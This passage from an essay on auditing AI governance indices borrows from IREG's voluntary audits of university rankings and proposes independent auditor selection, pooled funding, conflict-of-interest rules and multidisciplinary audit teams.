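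IREG also publishes its decision and a summary report but not the scores. A reader can't tell whether a ranking passed with 108 points or 170, although IREG expects rankings to publish their own scores in full. Auditors visit the ranking organisation only if it invites them. Because audits are voluntary, the absence of one could mean that a ranking is poor or that nobody applied.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

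An AI index could keep the useful parts of IREG's procedure but take control of it away from the publisher, most simply by having someone else choose the auditor. Foundations and governments that fund indices could pay into a common fund, and a university or national statistics office with no index of its own could pick auditors from a public list. The fund should agree the fee before the work begins and pay it whatever the result. The publisher could correct factual mistakes in the draft audit report but not stop its release.

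The auditor should have no financial interest in an AI developer or in the index, and should not have helped to design the index. Both rules are needed because a statistician with no ties to industry may still be reluctant to criticise a method they recommended, and a consultant who has never seen the index may work for a company whose framework supplied its criteria. No one person is likely to know enough statistics, law and AI safety for the whole audit, so a small team would work better. The team should include somebody who can read the laws behind the scores, because recalculating a ranking won't show that a researcher misunderstood a statute.

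Publishers have little reason to accept such an audit if it might embarrass them. Funders could make it a condition of their grants, and governments could ask for one before using an index as a benchmark. Outsiders don't need permission to audit an index that already publishes its data. For example, two coders could trace the 38 indicators in the Global Index on Responsible AI and run the removal test with the team's own script.
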